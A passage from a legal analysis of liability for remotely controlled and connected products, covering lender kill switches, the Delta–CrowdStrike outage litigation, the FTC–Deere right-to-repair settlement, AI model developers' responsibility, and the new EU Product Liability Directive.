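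The contract warned the borrower about the switch and limited the lender's liability. Louisiana, Montana and Virginia do not enforce advance waivers of liability for physical injury. Most other states refuse to enforce waivers that cover gross negligence or deliberate harm, but carefully written terms can protect a company from claims of ordinary negligence. The maker of Garadget, a connected garage-door opener, disconnected a customer's unit from its server after an angry review. Crootof thinks a court would probably treat that disconnection as deliberate and ignore the waiver, but might enforce the waiver if software had disabled the door automatically after a missed payment.

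Warranty law mostly concerns the condition of goods on the day of sale, and the car worked then. If the product is mainly a service, as Alexa arguably is, the implied warranty may not apply. If it does apply, the company has probably disclaimed it.

Product liability is more promising, because a company cannot contract out of it. But the device had no manufacturing defect and the contract warned about the switch, so the borrower could claim only that the design was defective. The borrower would have to propose a reasonable alternative, such as a device that never cuts out at an intersection. Crootof expects the maker to reply that this would cost too much, need new software and amount to a different product. Courts sometimes accept that last argument. In 2016 the Alabama Supreme Court rejected a claim that a smoke alarm should have used two kinds of sensor, because a two-sensor alarm would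 have been a different product. This argument seems weaker for starter-interrupt devices, since one that acted only while the engine was off would still do its job.

The difficulty in negligence is whether the lender owed the borrower any duty of care, which Crootof thinks may depend on the comparison a judge chooses. A repossession agent owes the borrower almost nothing. A utility company must give notice that reflects the harm a cut-off is likely to cause. A landlord must protect tenants from foreseeable dangers, but owes them much less once they stop paying rent. The lender can also argue that someone else caused the injury. In *Stahlecker v. Ford Motor Co* (2003), a Nebraska case, a woman's car failed in a remote area and a man found and murdered her. The court dismissed her parents' claim because the crime was an independent cause. Other courts have been more generous to plaintiffs.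 In Massachusetts an inn was liable to guests hurt in a fire set by an arsonist, because it had no proper escape route and injury in a fire was foreseeable.

Crootof's account is partly a prediction, because she found few rulings on remote interference and argues mainly from how judges have treated other products. She thinks the case for a duty is easiest when a company promises that a device will reduce a physical danger, then interferes with the device and makes it fail. An airbag vest switched off by mistake fits that description. A vest that stops after a missed payment is a harder case, because Crootof thinks it much less clear what a company owes a customer who has broken the contract.

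### Three new duties

Crootof proposes making it harder for companies to enforce liability waivers and easier for customers to prove causation. She also suggests three forms a wider duty could take.

One proposal is an implied warranty of reasonable interference, a promise built into every contract that the company will alter or disable the device only in reasonable ways. This would fit a lapse better than existing warranties because it would cover what the company does after the sale. But companies routinely disclaim implied warranties, so it would do little unless the law barred them from disclaiming this one. The more serious objection is that it would make credit more expensive, since starter-interrupt devices help high-risk borrowers get loans at all.

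How much more loans would cost depends on what counts as reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender loses $900 on the average high-risk borrower without the device and $500 with it. Banning the device would add $400 to the cost of each loan. If the law instead required ten days' notice and an emergency start, and this raised the average loss to $550, each borrower would pay about $50 more. Many borrowers would probably pay that to be able to drive to a hospital, so the objection is much stronger against a ban than against a reasonableness rule.

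Crootof's second suggestion is a new category of product defect, the interference defect. Apparently, a company's remote actions could make a product defective even if its original design was sound. That would avoid the Kansas requirement that a defect date from manufacture. It would probably also let injured bystanders sue, as they can over other product defects.

The main risk is that companies would send fewer remote fixes. In 2018 Tesla shortened the Model 3's braking distance by 19 feet with an over-the-air update after Consumer Reports criticised it. If any update could count as a new defect, but leaving a known flaw alone could not, a cautious company would leave more flaws alone. Another software update stopped some Jeeps from shifting into neutral by themselves, but also disabled some four-wheel-drive functions. In 2017 a New York bankruptcy judge noted, without deciding, that this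 might support a separate claim. Limiting interference defects to changes that remove or weaken a safety function would reduce the risk, though one change can both fix a danger and remove a function, as the Jeep update did.

Her third suggestion is to treat these companies as fiduciaries, which, like trustees and lawyers, must put the other person's interests ahead of their own. Crootof worries that a company that watches its customers could time a cut-off for when it would hurt them most, such as just before a flight. She also describes how Sonos, a speaker maker, told owners in 2017 that it would stop sending necessary software updates unless they accepted a new privacy policy. Either act would probably breach a fiduciary's duty to its customers.

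A lender cannot be loyal to a borrower while trying to disable the borrower's car over an unpaid debt, so a full fiduciary duty would make most cut-offs for non-payment unlawful, including harmless ones. Such a duty suits a company that controls someone's pacemaker much better than one that rents out a speaker. For most products, a ban on retaliatory cut-offs and on withholding safety fixes to win other concessions would deal with the worst behaviour with fewer drawbacks.

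Of the three, the warranty seems most useful for a lapse, provided companies cannot disclaim it. The interference defect matters more for bad updates and for bystanders.

### Why losing money is different from getting hurt

Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm to others, but no such general duty to avoid accidentally causing purely economic loss. In *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, Musser (2025) starts from this distinction and asks when software companies should pay for the financial losses their mistakes cause.

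Most reform proposals would make companies liable only for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that hackers can exploit. Musser thinks this leads to strange results and compares two incidents that each caused about $10 billion in losses. In 2017 Russian-backed hackers slipped the NotPetya malware into accounting software made by Linkos Group, a Ukrainian company that almost certainly could not have stopped them. In 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed computers around the world with its own faulty update. Under most of the proposals, Linkos could be liable but CrowdStrike could not.

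Musser would limit who can sue over software flaws of any kind. Developers would owe a duty only to people in "near-privity", meaning those with a contract with the developer or something close to one. Courts would judge the developer's work much as they judge a lawyer's in a malpractice case. Musser's definition of software includes AI models, so the limit would also apply to AI developers.

The limit exists to prevent what lawyers call crushing liability. One bad update can stop thousands of businesses at once, and each stoppage also costs their customers and suppliers money. A software supplier could not predict or insure a bill that large. Businesses can also plan for their own losses. An airline knows far better than its software supplier what a day without flights would cost, and it can buy insurance or pay more for a higher cap on the supplier's liability. Some of the money also isn't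 lost to society, because a passenger who gives up on one airline may buy a ticket from another.

None of this works well for injuries. Nobody benefits from a broken spine, and a rider who accepts terms on a phone is not setting a price for one. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, presumes that a clause limiting damages for bodily injury from consumer goods is too unfair to enforce, but makes no such presumption for commercial losses. European law goes further and forbids makers to exclude liability for injuries from defective products. The American presumption covers only goods, however. Crootof doubts that courts would readily apply it when a company ends a service or when the injury is indirect, and a lapsed safety subscription could involve both.

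### Delta and the faulty update

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released an update to its Falcon security software that crashed Windows computers worldwide. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, though it saved $50 million on fuel, Gizmodo reported. CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the company's liability should be less than $10 million, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). If he is right, the contract limits Delta to recovering about 2% of its claimed losses.

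Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024 for breach of contract, computer trespass and gross negligence, among other claims. Gross negligence roughly means a failure to take even slight care, and this claim matters most because American courts often refuse to enforce a liability limit against it. CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let most of it go ahead. She noted Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have caught the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. She also cited the public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong", according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*.

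CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reported that the judge rejected or narrowed Delta's fraud claim, and that Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. CrowdStrike still maintains that the contract limits any damages to single-digit millions. Discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, was still under way when CrowdStrike reported on the quarter ending in April 2026. No court seems to have ruled on the cap since.

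CrowdStrike has a reasonable defence on the facts. It says the update passed its validation checks despite containing bad data, which suggests it took some care. Delta can answer that running the update on one machine would have cost almost nothing and the possible damage was enormous. Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier, whom Musser cites, argued that CrowdStrike should have sent the update to 1% of its users, then 10%, then everyone. ASIS International reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft have also criticised Delta for refusing offers of help, so Delta may have to show that its slow recovery was not its fault.

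In court, CrowdStrike can argue that Delta, a large company, chose to buy at a price that reflected the liability cap. If a customer could escape the cap just by alleging gross negligence, the cap would fail in the disasters it was written for. The outage cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5.4 billion. Paying every customer in full would have cost CrowdStrike many times the roughly $196 million in expenses, after insurance, that it had recorded for the incident and related matters by April 2026.

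The argument for the gross negligence exception is that a supplier protected by a liability cap has little financial reason to prevent its worst mistakes. A cap is a fair way to divide the cost of ordinary errors, which every software company makes. But Delta is unlikely to have meant to accept the risk of an untested update, if that is what it received. The exception should stay, but courts should demand real proof of gross negligence so that it doesn't make the cap meaningless.

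Crootof expects trespass claims like Delta's to fail because customers consent to remote changes when they accept the terms. But Delta alleges that CrowdStrike installed an unauthorised back door, and the judge let the claim proceed. Consent to some remote changes may therefore not cover all of them, at least for a customer with Delta's legal resources.

### People who never agreed

A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so a driver's waiver does not cover pedestrians or passengers, such as the two-year-old in the stolen Volkswagen. A hospital may accept a monitor's terms without its patients ever seeing them. Children can generally cancel contracts they make, and courts disagree about whether a parent can waive a child's injury claim in advance.

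A waiver can also bind one person without binding the people around him. In 2016 a man passed out at the wheel from low blood sugar and crashed. He sued Dexcom, claiming that the alarm on its glucose monitor had not gone off. If he had accepted a waiver, Dexcom could have tried to use it against him, but not against another driver he might have hit. Crootof quotes two lawyers who advise device companies and suggest building the equivalent of a click-through agreement into how a device works, so that everyone who uses it must agree. That could bind a guest who borrows a treadmill, but not a pedestrian who never uses the device that injures him.

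An outsider who isn't bound by the terms may still lose a claim, because the company may have owed them no duty. Under the California rule that Crootof cites, a utility generally owes no duty to someone outside its contracts who is injured when service is interrupted. By contrast, Illinois's highest court held in 1986 that a contractor who had installed a fire alarm could be liable to the neighbours after the alarm failed and a small fire spread through the building. The alarm is the closer comparison for a safety feature, because its whole purpose was to protect people from fire.

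Other laws can also defeat an outsider's claim. Airline passengers whose flights had been delayed or cancelled sued CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance. They had no contract with CrowdStrike, so its liability cap could not apply to them. But according to CrowdStrike (2025), a federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in 2025 because the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 overrides state-law claims related to airline services. The passengers' appeal was still pending in March 2026, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*. They would also have had difficulty under Musser's proposal, since they had lost time and money and were not CrowdStrike's customers.

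A company can still use its terms to require business customers to reimburse it for damages it has to pay to outsiders. A taxi firm, for example, could end up paying for an injury caused by its cars' software. The injured pedestrian can still sue the software company, but that company then has less reason to prevent such injuries.

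## Who may repair or modify the product, and who answers for the result?

A company can also avoid paying for an injury by showing that someone else changed the product after the sale. That defence makes sense for an old cultivator, which any farmer with a wrench can alter. It is harder to apply when the maker uses software to control who can repair the product. American law has no general rule that a company which keeps repairs to itself must carry them out. But a federal antitrust case has led the tractor maker Deere to agree to share its repair tools.

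### How Deere kept repairs with its dealers

Large John Deere tractors and combine harvesters cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and can last 20 years or more. Each can have more than 20 electronic control units, small computers that monitor and run its functions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces competition law, sued Deere in January 2025 over its restrictions on repairing these machines.

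According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2025), a mechanic who replaces a control unit must also load Deere's software onto it, using a file from Deere's server. Some sensors and valves need the same step, usually called parts pairing. Pairing required the full version of the Service ADVISOR program, which Deere licensed only to its dealers, so a farmer could fit the right part correctly and still need a dealer to make it work.

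Deere sold owners a weaker version of its diagnostic software for $3,160 for the first year and $2,560 for each renewal. It gave less diagnostic information, could not reprogram control units and had no access to Deere's database of known problems and solutions. Owners often could not tell from a fault code whether they would need a dealer, so some took machines to one for jobs they could have done at home. A company witness said Deere kept no list of the codes that owners could resolve themselves, and that making one would take 16 hours of engineers' time per model, among other work.

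A maker that can send over-the-air updates can add a software lock years after the sale. Echelon, which makes exercise bikes and rowers, sent an update that blocked QZ, an independent app that had worked with its machines for more than five years, according to Fight to Repair's *Gotcha! How Smart Device Makers Are Using Software Updates To Seize Control*. Futurehome, a Norwegian company, began charging about 30,000 owners of its smart-home hubs $117 a year and disabled the hubs' local functions for those who didn't pay. The YouTuber Louis Rossmann offered $5,000 to anyone who could restore those functions.

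Rossmann also offered legal help to developers, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids people to bypass locks that protect copyrighted software, even on a device they own. The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions that let owners bypass the lock, but these do not require the maker to provide the files and tools needed to finish the repair.

### The case against Deere

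The FTC and the states of Illinois and Minnesota accused Deere of monopolising the repairs that needed the full software. Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin joined the case in February 2025. Deere's dealers did all these repairs, at $130 to $200 an hour, while independent mechanics almost always charged substantially less. The FTC said Deere's motive was to sell its own parts, which dealers nearly always fit, while farmers often choose cheaper ones. It quoted a Deere executive as saying that with the machine in the shop, "we can control the parts going on the machine". Another employee expected the price of the owners' version of the software to put off nearly all customers, but thought that offering it would mean Deere could no longer be accused of withholding it.

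Deere said the FTC had taken such remarks out of context. In a public statement quoted in DTN's *John Deere Fires Back at FTC Lawsuit* (2025), it complained that the suit came "on the eve of a change in administration" and ignored its progress on self-repair. In its formal answer, Deere & Company (2025) said the limits protected customers' safety, security and the environment, and argued that the FTC had no authority to bring the case in that court. *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026) reported that Deere also argued it could not monopolise repair services that it did not directly provide. In June 2025 the judge rejected Deere's second attempt to end the case early, calling it "predictable" and "derivative", according to Law360.

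Deere settled on 8 July 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) requires Deere to offer owners and independent mechanics, for ten years, repair tools equivalent to those its dealers have. These include tools to pair parts, clear fault codes, reset electronic locks and restart a machine after an emissions-related shutdown. Deere must add the remaining functions, such as reprogramming a machine offline, by the end of 2026. It must offer any new repair tool to everyone once more than half of its American dealer locations have it.

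Deere may charge for all this, but only on "fair and reasonable" terms, which depend partly on whether farmers and mechanics can afford them. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2026) explained that this test should stop Deere from offering tools at prices few people can pay. He had voted against filing the suit, partly because he thought it disrupted settlement talks that could have helped farmers sooner.

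Owners will also be able to see any open recalls on their machines and Deere's "product improvement programs", including those it labels "fix as fail". Judging by the label, dealers make those repairs only after something breaks. This part of the settlement works like a post-sale warning, which owners of the 1953 Buick never got.

Deere's settlement with the FTC has gaps. One supplier, which the order calls "Company A", makes the engines for some Deere models, and Deere needs its approval before opening certain functions on them. A farmer may therefore be locked out by a company they have never dealt with. The order also covers only farm equipment. A separate suit over Deere's construction and forestry machines continues, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit*.

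The order has the force of law only when the judge signs it, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in late July 2026. Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. In April, farmers had reached a separate class-action settlement in which Deere promised to pay $99 million and provide digital repair tools for ten years. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* put each farmer's share at roughly $395 after legal fees. In August, Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) projected that the court would approve that deal after the new year.

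Enforcement will probably matter more than the list of tools. Deere promised farmers better access in a 2023 agreement with the American Farm Bureau Federation. Colorado passed a law that year requiring makers of farm equipment to share their repair tools, but the FTC alleged that Deere kept selling the same limited version of its tools there as elsewhere. Under the new order, Deere must report to the FTC every 60 days until it has released all the tools, then once a year. It must also pass on complaints about access or retaliation by dealers.

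Farmers have been slow to adopt the repair tools already available. Deere's newer repair software, PRO Service, had about a thousand daily users a year after its launch, according to a Wired article quoted in Tsai (2026), *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*. Farmers need such a tool only when something breaks, and Wired found that Deere had trouble even making customers aware of it, so the low number doesn't necessarily mean demand is weak.

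### Do locks make repairs safer?

Deere's safety argument could be right even if the company also made money from the locks. Farm machines kill people, as the makers of folding cultivators learned, and a badly calibrated machine may behave in ways its driver doesn't expect. Dealers' technicians are trained on Deere's equipment, and the locks also deter thieves.

The risk depends largely on what the tool lets its user change. According to the FTC, the dealers' version installs Deere's files without letting the technician alter them or read the source code. A farmer with the same tool could put Deere's software on a new part but could not alter that software. The remaining danger is bad workmanship, such as a wrong setting or a skipped test, which was also possible on older, purely mechanical tractors.

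Resetting locks and overriding emissions shutdowns are riskier, because a thief could use the first and a polluter the second. The order allows both only for diagnosis, maintenance or repair. Deere can verify who is using the tools and can require the owner's consent before an independent mechanic works on a machine. A determined thief may still get around these checks, so allowing lock resets weakens security.

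The FTC called Deere's concerns a pretext. It quoted a dealer who described environmental compliance as "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation". It also said Deere staff knew of Environmental Protection Agency guidance that emissions repair tools should be available to owners and independent shops as well as dealers. This is good evidence about the environmental argument but weak evidence about safety, because a company with a selfish motive can still be right about a danger. The more useful allegation is that Deere already allowed such repairs in other countries, and that American car and truck makers did so too. If so, regulators could check whether accidents were more common after independent repairs in those places. Deere denied the allegation about itself and said it did not know enough about the car and truck industries to respond to the other.

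A fair comparison must also include owners who neither pay a dealer nor wait for one. The Drive, which Tsai also quotes, reported that farmers had resorted to hacking their tractors' software to get them running again. Others may keep using a faulty tractor through the harvest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 machines develop a dangerous fault in a year:

- If only dealers can repair them, 9,000 owners go to a dealer and 1,000 carry on with a faulty or hacked machine. Dealers botch 1 repair in 1,000, which causes 9 accidents, and 2% of the other machines have an accident, which adds 20. The total is 29.
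- If anyone can repair them, 5,000 owners use a dealer, 4,800 use an independent mechanic or do the work themselves, and 200 carry on. Even if the second group botches three times as many repairs as dealers do, the total is about 23.

In this example, opening up repair is safer even though independent repairs are worse. But if only 300 owners had kept using the product unrepaired when dealers had a monopoly, the lock would have been safer, with about 16 accidents. The share of owners who put off repairs therefore matters as much as the skill of independent mechanics. That share probably varies a lot between a combine in harvest season and a car with a garage nearby.

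Remote access is a harder problem. Massachusetts law gives car owners and independent garages access to the repair data that cars send wirelessly to their makers. A mechanic with a cable can affect one car at a time, but a flaw in a system open to thousands of garages could let an attacker reach many cars from anywhere. That risk is a good reason to treat reading data differently from sending commands. A garage can learn remotely that a sensor has failed without being able to change the braking software, and a maker could require the mechanic to be beside the car for any change that affects safety.

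Carmakers also cite safety when they keep control of features they have already sold. *Driving into a Paywall* (Shapiro and Forelle, 2024) argues that carmakers could achieve the safety advances they cite without locking features behind subscriptions. That is plausible, because a carmaker needs a secure connection to send a safety fix but does not need to be able to charge for heated seats.

### Who answers for a changed product?

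Strict liability generally applies only if the product reached the injured person without substantial change. If a mechanic removes the guard from a press and the press then crushes someone's hand, the maker can raise the alteration defence, arguing that the danger did not exist when it sold the machine. European law uses a related idea, "substantial modification", to decide when someone who changes a product takes on the maker's responsibilities.

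The defence applies only if the change contributed to the injury, so a farmer who fitted a different seat can still sue over defective brakes. Courts disagree about changes the maker could have foreseen. Some reject the claim after any substantial alteration, while others ask whether the maker should have expected the change and designed against it, for example with a guard that users had less reason to remove. Under the second approach, a lock can help the maker in court because it shows that the maker tried to prevent a dangerous change.

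The alteration defence doesn't fit paired parts well. Suppose an independent mechanic replaces a failed control unit with a genuine Deere one and loads Deere's file with Deere's tool, and the tractor lurches forward and injures someone. If the file contained a bug, Deere should answer for the injury, because the mechanic restored the machine as Deere intended. If the mechanic calibrated the unit badly, the mechanic should answer for it. Deere may have a record of which file the tool installed and which tests the mechanic ran. Courts should be sceptical when a maker keeps such records but raises the defence without producing them.

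The maker of a connected product may also be the one that modified it. Shapiro and Forelle describe a 2023 lawsuit in which Tesla owners alleged that a mandatory update had cut their cars' range by as much as 20%, and that some of them had to pay for new batteries. A maker can hardly blame an outsider for its own update, so at most it can argue that the owner agreed to the update or that it caused no harm.

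A manufacturer that lets only its dealers make repairs may still avoid responsibility for their mistakes. Deere told the court that its dealers were independent businesses and that it did not provide repairs itself. If a dealer botches a repair, Deere could make much the same argument against an injured farmer, who would then have to sue the dealer. That may be acceptable when the farmer chose the dealer from several mechanics. But when Deere's software left the farmer no other choice, Deere has controlled who could do the work without accepting responsibility for the quality of the repair.

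### If nobody else may repair it

This gap is the best reason to think that a maker that forbids anyone else to repair its product should have to repair it. Courts that refused to impose a duty to update were mostly dealing with products the maker no longer controlled, and the owner of an old press could hire someone else to fit a guard. A maker that locks out everyone else keeps control and leaves the owner no alternative, which looks like the "controlling relationship" that the Michigan judges mentioned in *Gregory*.

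In tort law, someone with no duty to rescue a stranger can still be liable for deliberately stopping another person from doing so. This helps explain why blocking a repair may be worse than declining to make one. The comparison is imperfect, since a software lock applies to everyone and the maker usually sets it long before any emergency.

Makers can reply that such a duty would punish them for securing dangerous equipment. In&motion, for example, has sound reasons to keep riders from rewriting the crash-detection algorithm in its airbag vest module, but a rival that let anyone alter its module would escape the duty. Some companies would respond by removing useful locks, or by sharing tools they believed were unsafe in untrained hands.

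A narrow duty would avoid much of this. It could cover only faults that endanger people and that the lock prevents anyone else from repairing. The maker could still charge a reasonable price where no recall law requires a free remedy. A company that already repairs its products would have little more to do. The duty would mainly affect companies that keep the lock but stop offering the repair, or that take so long that owners keep using a dangerous machine.

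Old products are the main difficulty with even a narrow duty, because few companies want to maintain software for as long as a tractor lasts. A maker could end its duty by releasing the tools, but it would then be unlocking the product just as it stopped watching for problems. Passing the tools to a few approved repairers would be safer. A duty also has little effect on a company with no money. Futurehome had gone bankrupt before its new owners began charging for the hubs, and a company in that position is unlikely to spend much on old devices. Requiring makers to deposit their tools with a third party in advance would protect the products' owners better than a right to sue.

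The Deere order opens the repair tools to others without requiring Deere to repair anything. This is probably better than a duty to repair for farm machines, because many farmers and local mechanics can do the work. A duty to repair suits products that almost nobody outside the company could safely fix, even with the tools.

### AI models that users can and cannot change

A hosted AI model runs on the computers of its developer or a cloud provider. Its users are in a weaker position than the farmer before the settlement, because they cannot inspect the model's internal workings or keep a copy of a version that worked well. They can change their instructions or check the model's answers, but only the developer can repair the model itself, and it can do so for everyone at once. The argument for linking exclusive control to a duty to repair therefore applies strongly to hosted models, at least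 where a fault could injure someone.

When a developer publishes a model for download, users can examine it, retrain it and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. The developer can publish a better version and warn people about the old one, but it cannot correct the copies they already have or make them switch. If a user trains away the model's safeguards and someone is hurt, the developer can argue that another person altered the product. The injured person can answer that the developer should have foreseen this, as with a machine guard that workers were likely to remove. The alteration defence would not cover a flaw that was already in the model at release.

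## What does European law require while the maker stays in control?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) ties liability to control, a link the Michigan judges only hinted at in *Gregory*. From 9 December 2026, a maker that can still send updates to a product will be liable for many defects that appear after the sale. The directive replaces a product liability directive of 1985.

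A directive sets the results that member states' national laws must achieve. Article 3 of this directive bars member states from giving injured people more or less protection than it provides, except where the text allows it. Liability under the directive is strict. Besides its binding articles, the directive has recitals, which are numbered paragraphs that explain the lawmakers' aims and help judges interpret the articles.

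The new rules cover products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026 (Article 2). Older products stay under the 1985 rules (Article 21). The original text had 9 December instead, which would have left products placed on the market that day outside both the old law and the new one. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

It can be unclear when a product was placed on the market. Article 4(8) defines this as the "first making available" of a product in the EU. Martin Schmidt-Kessel, a professor of consumer law who gave evidence to the German parliament, takes this to mean the launch of the whole product line, not the sale of each unit (Schmidt-Kessel (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). If he is right, an airbag module bought in 2027 could stay under the old law because that model went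 on sale years earlier. Dating each unit separately seems to fit the text better, since Article 17 counts from the date of "the defective product which caused the damage". Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules.

### Software as a product

Article 4(1) includes software in the definition of a product, which settles a question that European lawyers, like American ones, have argued about. Under Recital 13, this applies whether the software sits on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied by subscription, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

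The directive also covers a "related service", meaning a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. Recital 17 gives the example of health monitoring that relies on a product's sensors. Internet access is not a related service, but a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection may be defective. In&motion's yearly check, which locks a module that has not been online, could be challenged on that ground.

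Recital 13 excludes information, however. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper publisher was not strictly liable for wrong health advice. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, says the same would hold if a chatbot gave the advice, even if following it injured someone (Wagner (2026), in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). He thinks this is right because the law on defects is poorly suited to weighing free speech against other rights. The EU abandoned a planned directive on AI liability that would have helped some of these claimants get evidence.

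The boundary will be hard to draw for AI. Schmidt-Kessel argues that faulty data can still count as a component of a product, so its supplier may be liable when a device acts on it. The directive may therefore not cover a model that tells a diabetic the wrong insulin dose, but it would cover the same model controlling an insulin pump. This is an odd result, because the patient suffers the same injury in both cases.

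### Liability for as long as the maker has control

Under the old rules, courts judged a product by its state when it left the factory. Schmidt-Kessel regards the end of that principle as the central change. The new rule works in three steps:

1. Article 7(2)(e) tells courts to consider the product's safety when the maker placed it on the market or, if the maker kept control, when the product left that control.
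2. Article 4(5) says a maker has control if it makes or authorises changes to the product, or if it has "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades".
3. Article 11(1)(c) lets a maker escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. Article 11(2) removes that defence for a product still in its control if the defect comes from a related service, from software or updates, from a lack of updates needed to maintain safety, or from a substantial modification.

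A maker stays in control as long as it can send updates, even if it has never sent any. Schmidt-Kessel describes this as keeping the product on a "digital leash". He also argues that a maker with this access can be liable for a faulty update that someone else supplied without the maker's consent, because the maker could have removed the fault. That seems harsh if an owner has deliberately installed rogue software, though the maker could then point to the owner's fault.

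These rules would have changed several of the American cases. Article 11(2) covers a bug introduced by an update, which the Kansas rule on post-sale warnings seems to leave out. A warning would also protect the maker less than it does under section 10 of the Restatement, because under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

Article 7(3) limits the duty: a better version does not, by itself, make an older one defective. In&motion's May 2022 update, for example, would not have been enough to prove that the earlier algorithm was defective. A rider without it would have to show that the earlier version was less safe than the public was entitled to expect. It will often be hard to tell whether a missing update was "necessary to maintain safety" or merely an improvement. NHTSA has the same difficulty when it decides which Tesla updates need a recall.

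The rule on control might also encourage a maker to give up the ability to update its products. But a connected product that nobody can patch may be defective from the start, especially if it fails safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements, which courts must consider under Article 7(2)(f).

### A substantial modification starts the clock again

The law treats a product almost as a new one after a large enough change. Under Article 4(18), a change is a "substantial modification" if product safety rules classify it as one. Where those rules set no threshold, the change must meet two conditions. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and it must create a new hazard, alter an existing one or raise the risk. Schmidt-Kessel reads the German bill as if either condition were enough, which would cover many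 more updates.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it to others becomes liable as its manufacturer (Article 8(2)). A company that retrains a downloadable AI model and sells the result could therefore become its manufacturer. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) similarly warns small firms that adapt an open-source project and sell it under their own name. Whoever modifies the product can escape liability for a defect in a part that the modification did not affect (Article 11(1)(g)).

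Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, asked for wording to reassure mechanics that they do not become manufacturers by making repairs that leave a product's performance, purpose and risks unchanged, particularly if they use original or equivalent parts. The government had already said this in its explanation of the bill.

A substantial modification also restarts the period in which people can claim. That period normally ends ten years after the maker placed the product on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear (Article 17). An injured person must also sue within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable (Article 16).

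A minor update does not restart the ten-year limit on claims. If a maker sold a device in January 2027 and sent it a faulty minor update in December 2036, an owner injured in February 2037 would have no claim under the directive, even though the faulty software was two months old. This result is inconsistent with the directive's own logic, since the maker was still in control when it sent the update. The owner could still sue for negligence under national law, which Article 2(4) leaves intact.

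### What people can claim, and what contracts cannot change

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and things used only for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. Januschewsky notes that claims for property damage will no longer carry a €500 deductible. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

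The directive does not cover pure financial loss, privacy violations or discrimination (recital 24). Neither Delta nor its stranded passengers could have used it to recover the cost of cancelled flights. The Shepherd family's distress while the two-year-old was missing would be covered only if it amounted to a medically recognised injury.

Article 15 bars contracts and national laws from limiting or excluding this liability towards an injured person. A clause like the one in In&motion's American terms would not protect the company against a claim by a European rider injured by a defective module.

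If a clothing brand builds In&motion's module into its vest and the module is defective, an injured rider can sue either company for full compensation (Articles 8 and 12). For products from outside the EU, the importer is liable as well as the maker.

### An update that misses a fall

In an invented case, Marta is 78 and lives alone in Germany. She pays €25 a month for a wristband that detects falls and alerts a call centre. The maker launched the product in January 2027 and sold her one that spring. In March 2028 the maker sends an update designed to cut false alarms. In April Marta slides off a kitchen chair and breaks her hip, and the wristband raises no alarm. Her daughter finds her 16 hours later, with kidney damage from lying on the floor.

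Marta must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it (Article 10(1)). Her claim covers the kidney damage, the longer stay in hospital and anything else that prompt help would have prevented, but not the broken hip, which the maker did not cause.

Marta has a good argument that the detector was defective, because Article 7(2)(i) requires courts to consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so. Recital 33 gives the example of a smoke alarm. But one missed fall does not settle the question, since no detector catches every fall and the test is what the public at large may expect. Suppose the maker's own tests showed that the old software caught 90 of every 100 slow falls and the new software caught 70. Marta would cite the drop. The maker could reply that, under Article 7(3), a better earlier version does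 not by itself make the current one defective. Marta would answer that, even without the comparison, a service sold to frail people should not miss nearly a third of their slow falls.

She can only make that argument if she has the test results. Once she has sued and presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the maker must disclose the relevant evidence it holds (Article 9). Her hospital records, the date of the update and the missing alarm would probably be enough. She could then ask for:

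- the sensor readings from her wristband on the day she fell
- the tests comparing the two versions of the software
- the reasons for changing the detection threshold
- complaints about missed falls since the update

The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, but a maker cannot refuse disclosure simply by calling its files confidential. The court can also require the maker to present technical evidence in an understandable form. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), this may mean compiling a new summary, and Belgium's government has accepted that the requirement goes beyond the country's existing rules on documents.

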